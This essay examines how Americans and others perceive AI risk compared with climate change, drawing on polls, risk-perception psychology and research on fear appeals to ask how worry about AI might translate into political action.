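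The share of Americans who picked AI as one of the likeliest ways for humanity to end hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although AI systems improved enormously. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey, 34 percent picked climate change and 16 percent picked AI, which also came behind pandemics and asteroids.

Polls from September 2026 look much more dramatic. Politico found that 63 percent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, Common Dreams reports, and nearly three-quarters told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The 63 percent includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk, and "could" is much weaker than "will". Neither result compares AI with climate change, so neither can show that Americans now fear AI more. But they are strong evidence that Americans have noticed the danger.

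Americans are also unusually gloomy about AI. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse. Nigeria had the highest net share who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Most polls comparing AI with climate change are American, so they probably overstate how much the rest of the world fears AI.

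### The Chapman survey

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that "we're more afraid of AI than we are of climate change." The claim comes from a survey of American fears that Chapman University in California has run since 2014. Researchers read out a long list of possible fears and rank them by the share of people who say they are afraid or very afraid. In April 2026 they questioned 1,221 adults. AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9 percent, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, at 49.7 percent. Climate change came roughly twentieth, just ahead of AI replacing people at work.

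So the headline is true of some AI fears and false of others. Even where AI leads, the gap may be small. The survey's margin of error is 3.79 points, so Popular Science calls the order of the third to tenth places a toss-up. Fears further down the list are also close together, with only about six points between the seventh and the twentieth in 2025. A gap of that size is probably real, but about half the country has each of the two fears.

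The wording of the two high-ranking items matters more than the margin. Corrupt government officials have topped the Chapman list for years, and economic collapse usually ranks near the top, so a question about AI harming politics or the economy links AI to something Americans already fear greatly. Some of the 51.9 percent may simply think that politics is in bad shape and that anything new will make it worse. AI also had at least five chances to rank highly, because the survey had separate questions about its effects on politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships. The fear that AI will hurt the environment is also partly an environmental fear.

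According to Popular Science, Chapman first asked about AI in 2026, but it had already asked about AI replacing workers in 2025. That question gives the fairest comparison between the two years. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) reports that 49.2 percent feared AI replacing workers in 2025 and 48.8 percent feared climate change. In 2026 climate change was slightly ahead, so the two fears were about level in both years. But in 2026 Chapman also asked about politics and the economy.

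| Survey | What people said | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobeScan, 2023 | It is a very serious problem | 64% | 26% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 52% | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, citing YouGov, 2023 | One of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 38% | 17% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | One of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 34% | 16% |
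| Chapman University, 2025 | Afraid or very afraid | 48.8% | 49.2% (replacing workers) |

### Few people put AI first

Many people who expect something terrible from AI still don't treat it as an important political issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. About 93 percent of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 percent of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

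If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent thought so and ranked AI highly. So roughly two-thirds of the 6 percent who put AI in their top two didn't think it likely to end humanity. They presumably had something else in mind, such as their jobs.

It is too strong to say that the rest don't care. A voter who worries about rent and medical bills has already used both choices. Some may also think extinction is likely but far off, or doubt that politicians could prevent it. It is also easy to tell a pollster that extinction is "likely". If a quarter of Americans believed it as firmly as they believe winter is coming, one would expect it to affect how they save and plan.

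Climate change has had the same problem, though more people name it when pollsters let them name many issues. ONS (2026) found that 53 percent of British adults in June 2026 called climate change and the environment an important issue facing the country, while 88 percent said so of the cost of living. People could clearly give many answers, since the percentages for the top three issues add up to 236. A limit of two answers would have cut the climate figure severely.

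Concern about both climate change and AI is near record levels in the United States. Jones (2026), in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, reports that 44 percent of Americans worry "a great deal" about climate change, against a high of 46 percent in 2020. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021 (Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)). These figures don't show that Americans fear AI more, because they measure different things. Jones's figure counts only the most worried people, while Pew's counts anyone whose concern outweighs their excitement, even if both are slight. Pew's question wouldn't work for climate change, since hardly anyone is excited about it.

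### Republicans, Democrats and the two dangers

Climate change divides Americans by party more than almost any other danger. In March 2025, 78 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans called it a major threat to the country, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025). The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* found a 66-point gap between the parties on whether climate change is a critical threat, compared with a 54-point gap on immigration.

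Democrats and Republicans differ very little on AI. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 36 percent of each group thought that the drawbacks of AI for society outweighed its benefits. Republicans were slightly more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction: 18 percent did, compared with 12 percent of Democrats.

The national average also hides a large difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 56 percent picked climate change as a cause of extinction and 12 percent picked AI. Republicans picked AI more often than climate change, by 18 percent to 12. YouGov interviewed only 286 Republicans, so their six-point difference could be chance, but they clearly don't share the Democrats' ranking. Because few Republicans picked climate change, telling a Republican audience to fear AI as much as it fears climate change may suggest that AI isn't worth worrying about.

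Whether Democrats and Republicans agree about AI depends on which harm a pollster mentions. Common Dreams also reports a September 2026 Associated Press poll that found about two-thirds of Democrats were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. In the same poll, about 60 percent of voters, whatever their party, supported limits on new data centres. People can oppose a data centre because of its carbon emissions or their own electricity bill, and only the first reason splits them by party.

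This agreement may not last. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) reports that in 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans said so. The evidence for warming grew stronger in those years, but the parties' leaders took opposite sides, and many voters followed them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same event against uncontrolled AI, so the parties' positions on AI are not yet fixed. But Common Dreams reports that Donald Trump had recently dismissed concern about AI's dangers as "a hoax", a word he has long used about climate change.

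### Dread and the unknown

Polls can show how many people are frightened, but they show little about why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill just as many. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues studied this question from the 1970s onwards. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, handguns and caffeine, on a list of characteristics, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which ratings tend to rise and fall together.

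*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two main groups of hazard characteristics, "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Hazards score highly on dread risk if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair, in that some people gain while others suffer. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by both science and the people exposed. Nuclear power scored highly on both, which helps explain why the public feared it much more than experts did. Dread risk was much more closely correlated than unknown risk with how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

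The table shows scores for climate change and two AI dangers on these characteristics, from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The scores are illustrative judgements, not survey results, and reflect how someone who believes in each danger would see it.

| Characteristic | Climate change | Loss of control of AI | AI taking jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Fatal | 4 | 7 | 2 |
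| Unfair | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Involuntary | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| **Dread (average)** | **5.2** | **6.4** | **4.4** |
| Hard to observe | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Delayed | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| New | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Poorly understood by science | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **Unknown (average)** | **3.4** | **5.8** | **3.2** |

In polls, Americans pick climate change over AI as a cause of extinction, and they fear AI taking jobs about as much as they fear climate change. Neither result matches these scores, which imply that loss of control should frighten people much more than climate change and job losses somewhat less.

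The most likely reason is that the high scores for loss of control depend on believing that it could happen. A sceptic who thinks people will always be able to switch a machine off might give loss of control 1 for "hard to control" and 2 each for "catastrophic" and "fatal". Its average dread score would then fall from 6.4 to 3.2, well below the score for climate change. Many people seem to be such sceptics. Rethink Priorities found that when Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, although the median was about 15 percent.

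This exposes a weakness in Slovic's approach. If people rate a hazard as catastrophic because they already think it is risky, the rating can't explain why they think it is risky. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made related criticisms. He also pointed out that the model is much worse at explaining differences between individuals than differences between hazards' average ratings. On his figures, it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

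Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain much either. In the 2025 Chapman survey, 25.9 percent feared "technology that I don't understand", about half as many as feared AI replacing workers. James Hammitt suggests that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar. That may be true of some, but many seem to fear losing a job, which they understand well.

### Learning from experience

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) asked in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* why global warming didn't scare people yet. People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a scientist's estimate, or from living through events. Weber argued that personal experience usually influences feelings more, and that it leads people to underestimate rare dangers.

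If a town has a 5 percent chance of a terrible flood each year, someone who lives there for ten years has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing one (0.95 to the tenth power). Most newcomers will therefore conclude from experience that the town doesn't flood. The minority who do see a flood may become more frightened than the odds justify, at least for a while.

Weber, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had shown the difference in a 2004 experiment. People chose between receiving 3 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble. Others learned the odds by pressing two buttons and seeing what each paid out, and 88 percent of them took it. Many had pressed the gambling button only a few times and seen few losses or none.

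People experience some effects of climate change directly, such as heatwaves and floods, though nobody can see the planet's average temperature. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for recipes and emails has hundreds of harmless experiences with AI, but these cannot show what a much more capable system would do. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody has ever experienced it.

If Weber is right, people who use AI most should fear it least. Marketplace reports that Chapman found this in 2026. YouGov found the opposite in 2023, when 63 percent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Age may explain part of YouGov's result, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, and younger people probably used AI more. The surveys also asked about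 different harms. Neither shows whether using AI changes how much people fear it, because people who are already frightened may avoid it.

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument reach a similar conclusion about voters. They think AI's dangers stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. They note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already gone furthest. Jain gives the example of abortion in the United States, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that it might take a crisis to make AI salient, which is close to Hinton's prediction of "a Chernobyl".

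### Does distance explain the calm?

Psychologists who study psychological distance say an event can feel remote in four ways. It can seem far off in time, far away in space, likely to happen to other people, or unlikely to happen at all. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman theorize that people think about remote events more abstractly, which would make those events harder to fear. Russell expresses a version of this idea when he complains about people who see that it's a nice day and think no further.

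Polls show some sign that people fear these threats more in general than for themselves. In Chapman's 2025 survey, 48.8 percent of Americans feared climate change, and 41.5 percent feared its effects where they lived. The gap is much bigger for AI. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62 percent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22 percent of those with a job were very or fairly worried about their own. Among people who hadn't retired, 35 percent worried about their future career. Some of this gap is reasonable, because not everyone who expects job losses should expect to lose their own job.

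There is only weak evidence for the popular advice, based on this theory, that telling people about their own town will make them care about climate change. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) surveyed people in Britain and found that those who felt climate change was close tended to be more concerned. But people who expected severe effects in distant, poorer countries also tended to be more prepared to act. In *Does Reduced Psychological Distance Increase Climate Engagement?*, Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018) found that making climate change seem nearer did not reliably increase support for action on it.

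Van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg (2023) go further in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated*, pointing to polls in which most people already think climate change is happening now and will affect their own area. If so, psychological distance can't be the main reason people do too little about it.

The theory may fit loss of control to AI better than it fits climate change, because people disagree about whether loss of control could happen at all. Doubt about whether something is possible differs from the other three kinds of distance. A forecast can correct a wrong impression about dates, but telling people who think a machine takeover is impossible that it could happen near them won't make it more plausible to them.

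### Growth that people underestimate

People are bad at judging quantities that grow by multiplication, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives more than 20,000, but most people guessed less than a tenth of that.

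The length of task that AI models can complete is a good example. METR's best figure for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, so it would have been about 13.5 hours 3.6 months earlier. Someone who draws a straight line through those two points will add 13.5 hours every 3.6 months and expect 72 hours after a year and 117 after two. Continued doubling gives about 270 hours after a year and about 2,700 after two, by which time it is more than 20 times the straight-line figure.

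The bias matters much less for carbon dioxide, whose concentration rises slowly enough that a straight line predicts it quite well for a decade or two. People make a different mistake about it. In 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney found that most of the graduate students they tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought carbon dioxide in the air would stop rising if emissions stopped growing. It would keep rising, just as a bath keeps filling while the tap runs at a constant rate. Both errors make people underestimate a danger, but they need different corrections.

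Exponential growth bias may not explain much of the public's calm about AI. Few people have seen a chart of METR's results, and people can't underestimate a trend they have never heard of. A straight line also isn't always the wrong guess, because exponential growth eventually stops, sometimes soon. The bias probably better explains why well-informed people misjudge the timing. The pace METR reported at Anthropic surprised even the professional forecasters of the AI Futures Project.

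### Is there only so much worry to go round?

Dihal feared that superintelligence would draw attention away from the climate. Weber's paper describes a similar idea from psychology, the "finite pool of worry", which she took from earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. According to this idea, people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Weber cites farmers in Argentina who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate. If the idea is right, people who warn about AI may be unintentionally reducing concern about climate change.

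The coronavirus pandemic was an unusually good test because it gave almost everyone a new worry at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same British people in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco and colleagues tested worry and attention separately in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). They found that the pandemic took attention away from climate change, but people who became more worried about one didn't become less worried about the other.

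YouGov's 2023 poll suggests the same. One in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction on the list, and 17 percent were concerned about none. If the worries were independent, multiplying the nine percentages together shows that less than 0.1 percent of people would be concerned about all nine. So worries occur together much more often than chance would produce. This is surely partly because nuclear weapons and world war are nearly the same fear, and it may be partly because some people tick the same box for every item. But if people had only a small pool of worry, concern about one cause should have made concern about the others less likely.

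Young Americans' survey answers also count against the idea. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, adults under 30 were about twice as likely as those over 65 to pick climate change as a cause of extinction (49 percent to 26) and about twice as likely to pick AI (21 percent to 11), even though each person could choose only three causes. Recent trends are also a problem for the idea, because concern about AI rose a great deal between 2021 and 2026, and Jones's figure for climate worry ended the period close to its record.

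None of these polls followed the same people as AI became more frightening, so fear of AI could still slightly reduce worry about climate change. Competition for attention is more plausible, because a newspaper has one front page and voters in The Argument's poll could name only two issues. A campaign about AI could therefore push climate change down the list of priorities without making anyone less worried about it.

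## Does fear make people act?

Frightening messages usually make people slightly more likely to do what the message recommends, which gives some support to Russell's claim that a little fear leads to earlier action. But most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, which can tell people to get vaccinated or see a doctor. Frightening messages seem to work less well for environmental dangers, where one person can do much less, and someone worried about AI has even fewer options.

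A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Its success depends partly on efficacy, people's belief that the recommended response works and that they can carry it out.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte wanted to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. Her answer, the extended parallel process model, appeared in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, illustrated it with skin cancer. People respond to a frightening message in these steps:

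1. They judge the threat, asking how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing.
2. If it worries them, they judge their efficacy, asking whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If they think they can avert the danger, they try to, for example by wearing sunscreen. Witte calls this danger control.
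4. If they think they can't, they try to get rid of the fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte calls this fear control.

The perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and their perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. They switch from danger control to fear control at what Witte calls the critical point, where the perceived threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the recommended response. A speaker who makes a danger sound worse without making the response more convincing may therefore cause people to give up.

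Efficacy is not enough by itself. In 1988, US officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but Witte reports that the public hardly responded, because people didn't take the threat seriously. Russell had this sort of case in mind, where a little fear might have helped.

One made-up message tells city residents that heatwaves will kill more of them unless the council plants trees and opens cool rooms, and asks them to email their councillor before Tuesday's vote. A second, also made up, says that companies are building machines that could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control them.

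| What the reader asks | Climate message | AI message |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Deaths in my city | The end of humanity |
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, especially if I am old or my flat is hot | Only if such machines are possible |
| Would the response work? | Cool rooms would probably help | The message doesn't recommend one |
| Could I do it? | Yes, an email takes five minutes | There is nothing to do |
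| Likely reaction | Email the councillor | Disbelief, or a change of subject |

The AI message would be better if it asked readers to email their representative in support of a law requiring companies to prove their systems safe. Anyone can send that email, but readers may doubt that it would make a difference, that the law would pass or that foreign companies would obey it.

Witte connects the model to Slovic's research on hazards. She suggests that dreaded hazards are those people perceive as highly threatening, and that unknown hazards are those they feel unable to do anything about. Loss of control of AI is both dreaded and unknown for people who believe in it, so Witte's model predicts that they will mostly try to control their fear.

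The model fits political dangers less well than medical ones. Witte counts angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as fear control. But residents can't make a reactor safe by themselves, and a protest might persuade a government to close it. The same is true of AI, so a campaigner would be wrong to treat angry protests as a failure.

Denial is also hard to distinguish from reasonable doubt. Someone who calls AI risk "hype" may be suppressing a fear or may have read the arguments and found them weak. If researchers count all disbelief as fear control, they can use the model to explain any failed message, including one that failed because it was wrong.

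### How well fear appeals work

The largest review of the evidence is by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*. They combined experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The measure of the effect, called d, makes different experiments comparable:

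d = (average score with the frightening message − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was 0.29 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50 percent.

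Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without. This supports Witte's view that efficacy matters. But under Witte's model, a frightening message with no believable response should make people less likely to act, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that backfired on average.

Messages did backfire in some small experiments. In one on bulimia, a message that described seeking help as difficult had an effect of −0.60, compared with 1.40 for a message that described it as easy. Each figure is based on only 22 people, so neither is reliable.

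The positive average for messages without an efficacy statement may not apply to AI. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows what to do, even if the picture comes with no advice, but most people don't know what to do about AI. Messages that cast doubt on the response are a better comparison, and *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined them separately. Messages that called the recommended action ineffective still had a positive average effect, of 0.23. When the message called the action difficult, the effect was only 0.09 and may have been zero.

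Bigsby and Albarracín also compared the two parts of efficacy. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended response works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could carry it out made almost no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). This was surprising because Albarracín, who also worked on the 2015 review, had recommended training people in the skills they need, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). Only one experiment had varied people's confidence in their own ability separately, so it is too early to discard her advice. If the result holds, it is a problem for AI campaigners, who can easily show people how to write to a politician but can't easily show that writing works.

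Russell asked for only "a little" fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that allowed a comparison of highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, and the average difference was −0.05, practically zero. This mildly supports Russell's view, since it suggests that a speaker gains nothing by terrifying people. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24, so terrifying messages might still be noticeably worse or better.

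Psychologists still disagree about fear appeals, partly because researchers measure attitudes and intentions much more often than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that looked only at behaviour and found no reliable effect in eight comparisons.

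The results for the environment are weaker still. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for environmental ones. An effect of 0.06 would put the average reader ahead of about 52 percent of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues had earlier reported 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, but they included attitudes, which Bigsby and Albarracín did not. That may explain much of the gap. If so, frightening people about the environment changes their opinions more than their actions.

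### Gloomy messages about the climate

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) makes the best-known case against frightening people about the climate. In two studies of how people respond to images of climate change, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found that frightening pictures attracted attention but generally didn't make people feel personally involved. Images connected with everyday concerns worked better. The studies relied on what people said about the pictures, so the findings are about engagement and don't show what people did afterwards.

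A frightening message can also make people doubt the danger. Mother Jones' *Hold the Doom and Gloom on Climate* describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, on people who believe the world is just and orderly. The researchers argue that dire warnings threaten this belief, and that some people protect it by denying global warming. Someone who trusts governments never to let companies endanger everyone might dismiss a warning about AI in the same way.

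Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly gave each person one of 11 short exercises, or a passage of literature for comparison. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task of searching for numbers, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

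Gloomy messages were the most effective at getting people to share, raising their willingness by 12.1 percent, but they reduced the number of pages people completed. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that these messages had no overall effect on belief in climate change or policy support. Among people with low or moderate belief, they reduced policy support.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that hearing about an enormous danger made planting a few trees seem futile, as Witte's model would predict. They also suggest that participants may have run out of time or patience, because the exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but the experiment can't show that helplessness caused them.

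People's willingness to share a warning may matter more for AI than for climate change. In 2021, few people had heard the case for AI risk, and someone who shared it might have reached a voter or an official who could act. But by 2026, most Americans had heard enough to tell pollsters they were concerned, so another alarming post probably achieves less.

Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points out of 100. This counts against the idea that a message has to be frightening to work. But the participants already believed strongly in climate change, averaging nearly 86 out of 100 on questions such as whether it seriously threatens humanity. Many of them were probably worried before they began, and the letter may have given them an outlet for that worry.

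Planting trees by searching for numbers also differs from political action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) examined actions closer to those AI campaigners want. It tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured public, political and financial support for climate action. Participants could write a letter to their representative, and the researchers delivered it.

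The most consistently successful message described campaigns that had worked and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Another of the best messages, which also worked on Republicans, said that pollution was spoiling America's sacred landscapes and that people must fight it "before it is too late". Because this second message was alarming, the experiment doesn't show that hope works and alarm fails, but both messages gave people something to fight for.

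### Climate anxiety and fatalism

Surveys give a more favourable picture of worry than the experiments do. In 2014, Nicholas Smith and Anthony Leiserowitz reported that Americans who felt worry, interest or hope about global warming were much more likely to support policies against it. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies of a total of 34,206 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety about the environment and action to protect it. The correlation was stronger for collective action, such as activism (0.36), than for private action, such as saving energy at home (0.22).

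This is the best evidence for Russell's side, since AI risk calls for collective action. But a correlation of 0.36 means anxiety accounts for only about 13 percent of the differences in how much people do. The results also varied so much that a new study could find a correlation anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups the most anxious people may do less than others.

The surveys also don't show that anxiety causes action. Activism could cause anxiety, because activists spend a lot of time reading about disasters. *What is 'climate anxiety'?* (Dunne, 2025) describes an analysis of 94 studies, which found that people who regularly encounter information about climate change, such as scientists and journalists, were more anxious. The analysis also linked anxiety to more action and worse wellbeing.

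Of the 94 studies, 56 took place in Europe and only one in Africa. The psychologist Charles Ogunbode told Dunne that researchers who interviewed young people in three African countries mostly found helpless pessimism. People who have little influence over their government, or whose country emits very little, may have good reason to feel helpless. Many countries are in a similar position on AI, because the leading companies are American or Chinese.

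Other recent studies suggest that worry alone is not enough to make people act. *Youth Perspectives on the Climate Crisis* found no link between worry and action among young people with average levels of motivation. The best predictor of action was being motivated by a belief that it was important. Worry was more closely linked to action among those who also enjoyed taking action or would have felt guilty if they didn't. *Climate change boredom* concludes from earlier research that worry motivates people mainly when they think they can do something effective, and that people who worry a lot but have little confidence that they can may respond with avoidance.

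The extreme form of helplessness is climate doomism, which *I have no future* defines as the belief that it is too late to act and that catastrophe is inevitable. The article argues that this belief leads to despair and undermines action, but it is a commentary, not an experiment. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed". The same generation organised the school strikes for the climate. Some respondents who agreed may only have been expressing how bad they think things are.

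People who say alarm works and people who say it causes fatalism are often measuring different things. The first group usually points to attitudes, support for policies and reported activism, and the second to feelings of helplessness or effort on a particular task. Alarm could increase support for a carbon tax while making people less willing to plant trees, because a tax might solve the problem and planting a few trees won't.

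Climate scientists can answer fatalism by saying that every fraction of a degree matters. This kind of answer is less natural for AI risk, because people tend to imagine that humanity either loses control of AI or doesn't. But a law that cut the chance of losing control from 20 to 15 percent would be very valuable, even though nobody could see the difference.

### What can a worried citizen do about AI?

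Most Americans already worry about AI, so lack of fear is probably not the main thing stopping them from acting. Many agree that the danger is serious but carry on as before because they can't see what else to do. The possible responses differ in how easy they are and how likely they are to work.

Voting is easy, but it is an imprecise way to influence AI policy. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and a candidate who is good on AI may be bad on everything else. Elections are also infrequent. If human-level AI is one to four years away, as Russell now thinks, Americans will have at most two more congressional elections before it arrives.

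People can write to a legislator at any time, and it takes a few minutes. Goldwert and colleagues cite research showing that American officials underestimate their constituents' support for clean energy, partly because they hear more from interest groups. Letters from voters might correct this, and could do the same for AI, where companies also have many lobbyists. A letter also has the advantage of being a single act. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). That comparison comes mostly from health messages, and the two groups of messages may have differed in other ways too.

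A letter asking for "action on AI" gives a politician little to do. It is better to ask for a specific policy, such as requiring proof of safety before release, which Russell and Hinton want. Voters can then ask whether their representative supports it and later check how they voted. Experts disagree, however, about which policies would work, so campaigners can honestly say that a law would help, but not that it alone will prevent catastrophe.

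A small chance of success can still justify acting. Suppose a million people campaign for a law that would reduce the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 8, and they have a 10 percent chance of getting it passed. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points on average. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 16 million lives saved, or 16 for each campaigner. These numbers are invented, but even if they were right, most campaigners would expect the law to fail, and if it passed, they would never know whether it had saved anyone. That makes it very hard to get people to feel that their campaigning is effective.

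### Recycling, carbon footprints and chatbots

Climate campaigners often give worried people small things to do at home, such as recycling, eating less meat or calculating their carbon footprint. These steps are clear, and people can start right away. They are an attractive model for communicating AI risk because they give people something to do about their fear.

Individual actions are less attractive as a way of reducing the danger. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, note that people prefer low-impact actions such as recycling to high-impact ones such as flying less. They tested 17 ways of encouraging 7,624 American adults to act, and feedback on carbon footprints failed to motivate people to change their behaviour. Thinking about the future worked best, according to Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate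 change is happening, but most don't act. Why?* (2025). The oil company BP developed the carbon footprint approach, and Sinclair and colleagues say that focusing too much on individual footprints may make policy changes seem less urgent.

Small steps don't always distract people from larger ones. In the 63-country experiment, participants who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees. That may only mean that concerned people do more of everything, but one would expect the opposite if planting a tree made people feel they had done their part.

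The household equivalent for AI would be to cancel a chatbot subscription, but this does less good than cutting household emissions. Driving less has a tiny but real benefit because it reduces carbon dioxide emissions, whereas a company that loses one subscriber will train its next model anyway. A mass boycott could cost the company enough to matter, but the subscribers would then be acting as a political movement.

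Opposing a local data centre is somewhere in between. Residents can attend a meeting and see the result, which gives them a stronger sense of efficacy than writing a letter about superintelligence. Goldwert and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of fossil fuel projects that faced social resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed, though some would have failed anyway. But a company that can't build in one town can often build in another. Unless many towns refuse, or the campaign leads to a wider law, the residents will have protected their water and electricity bills without doing much about loss of control.

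## How do different ways of describing AI risk change what people think?

When Americans have to choose between warnings about AI, they find those about jobs and children most compelling and those about extinction least compelling. This is the main result of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a message test, which measures how people respond to different wordings.

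The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

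Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

In this invented example, ten people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
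| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

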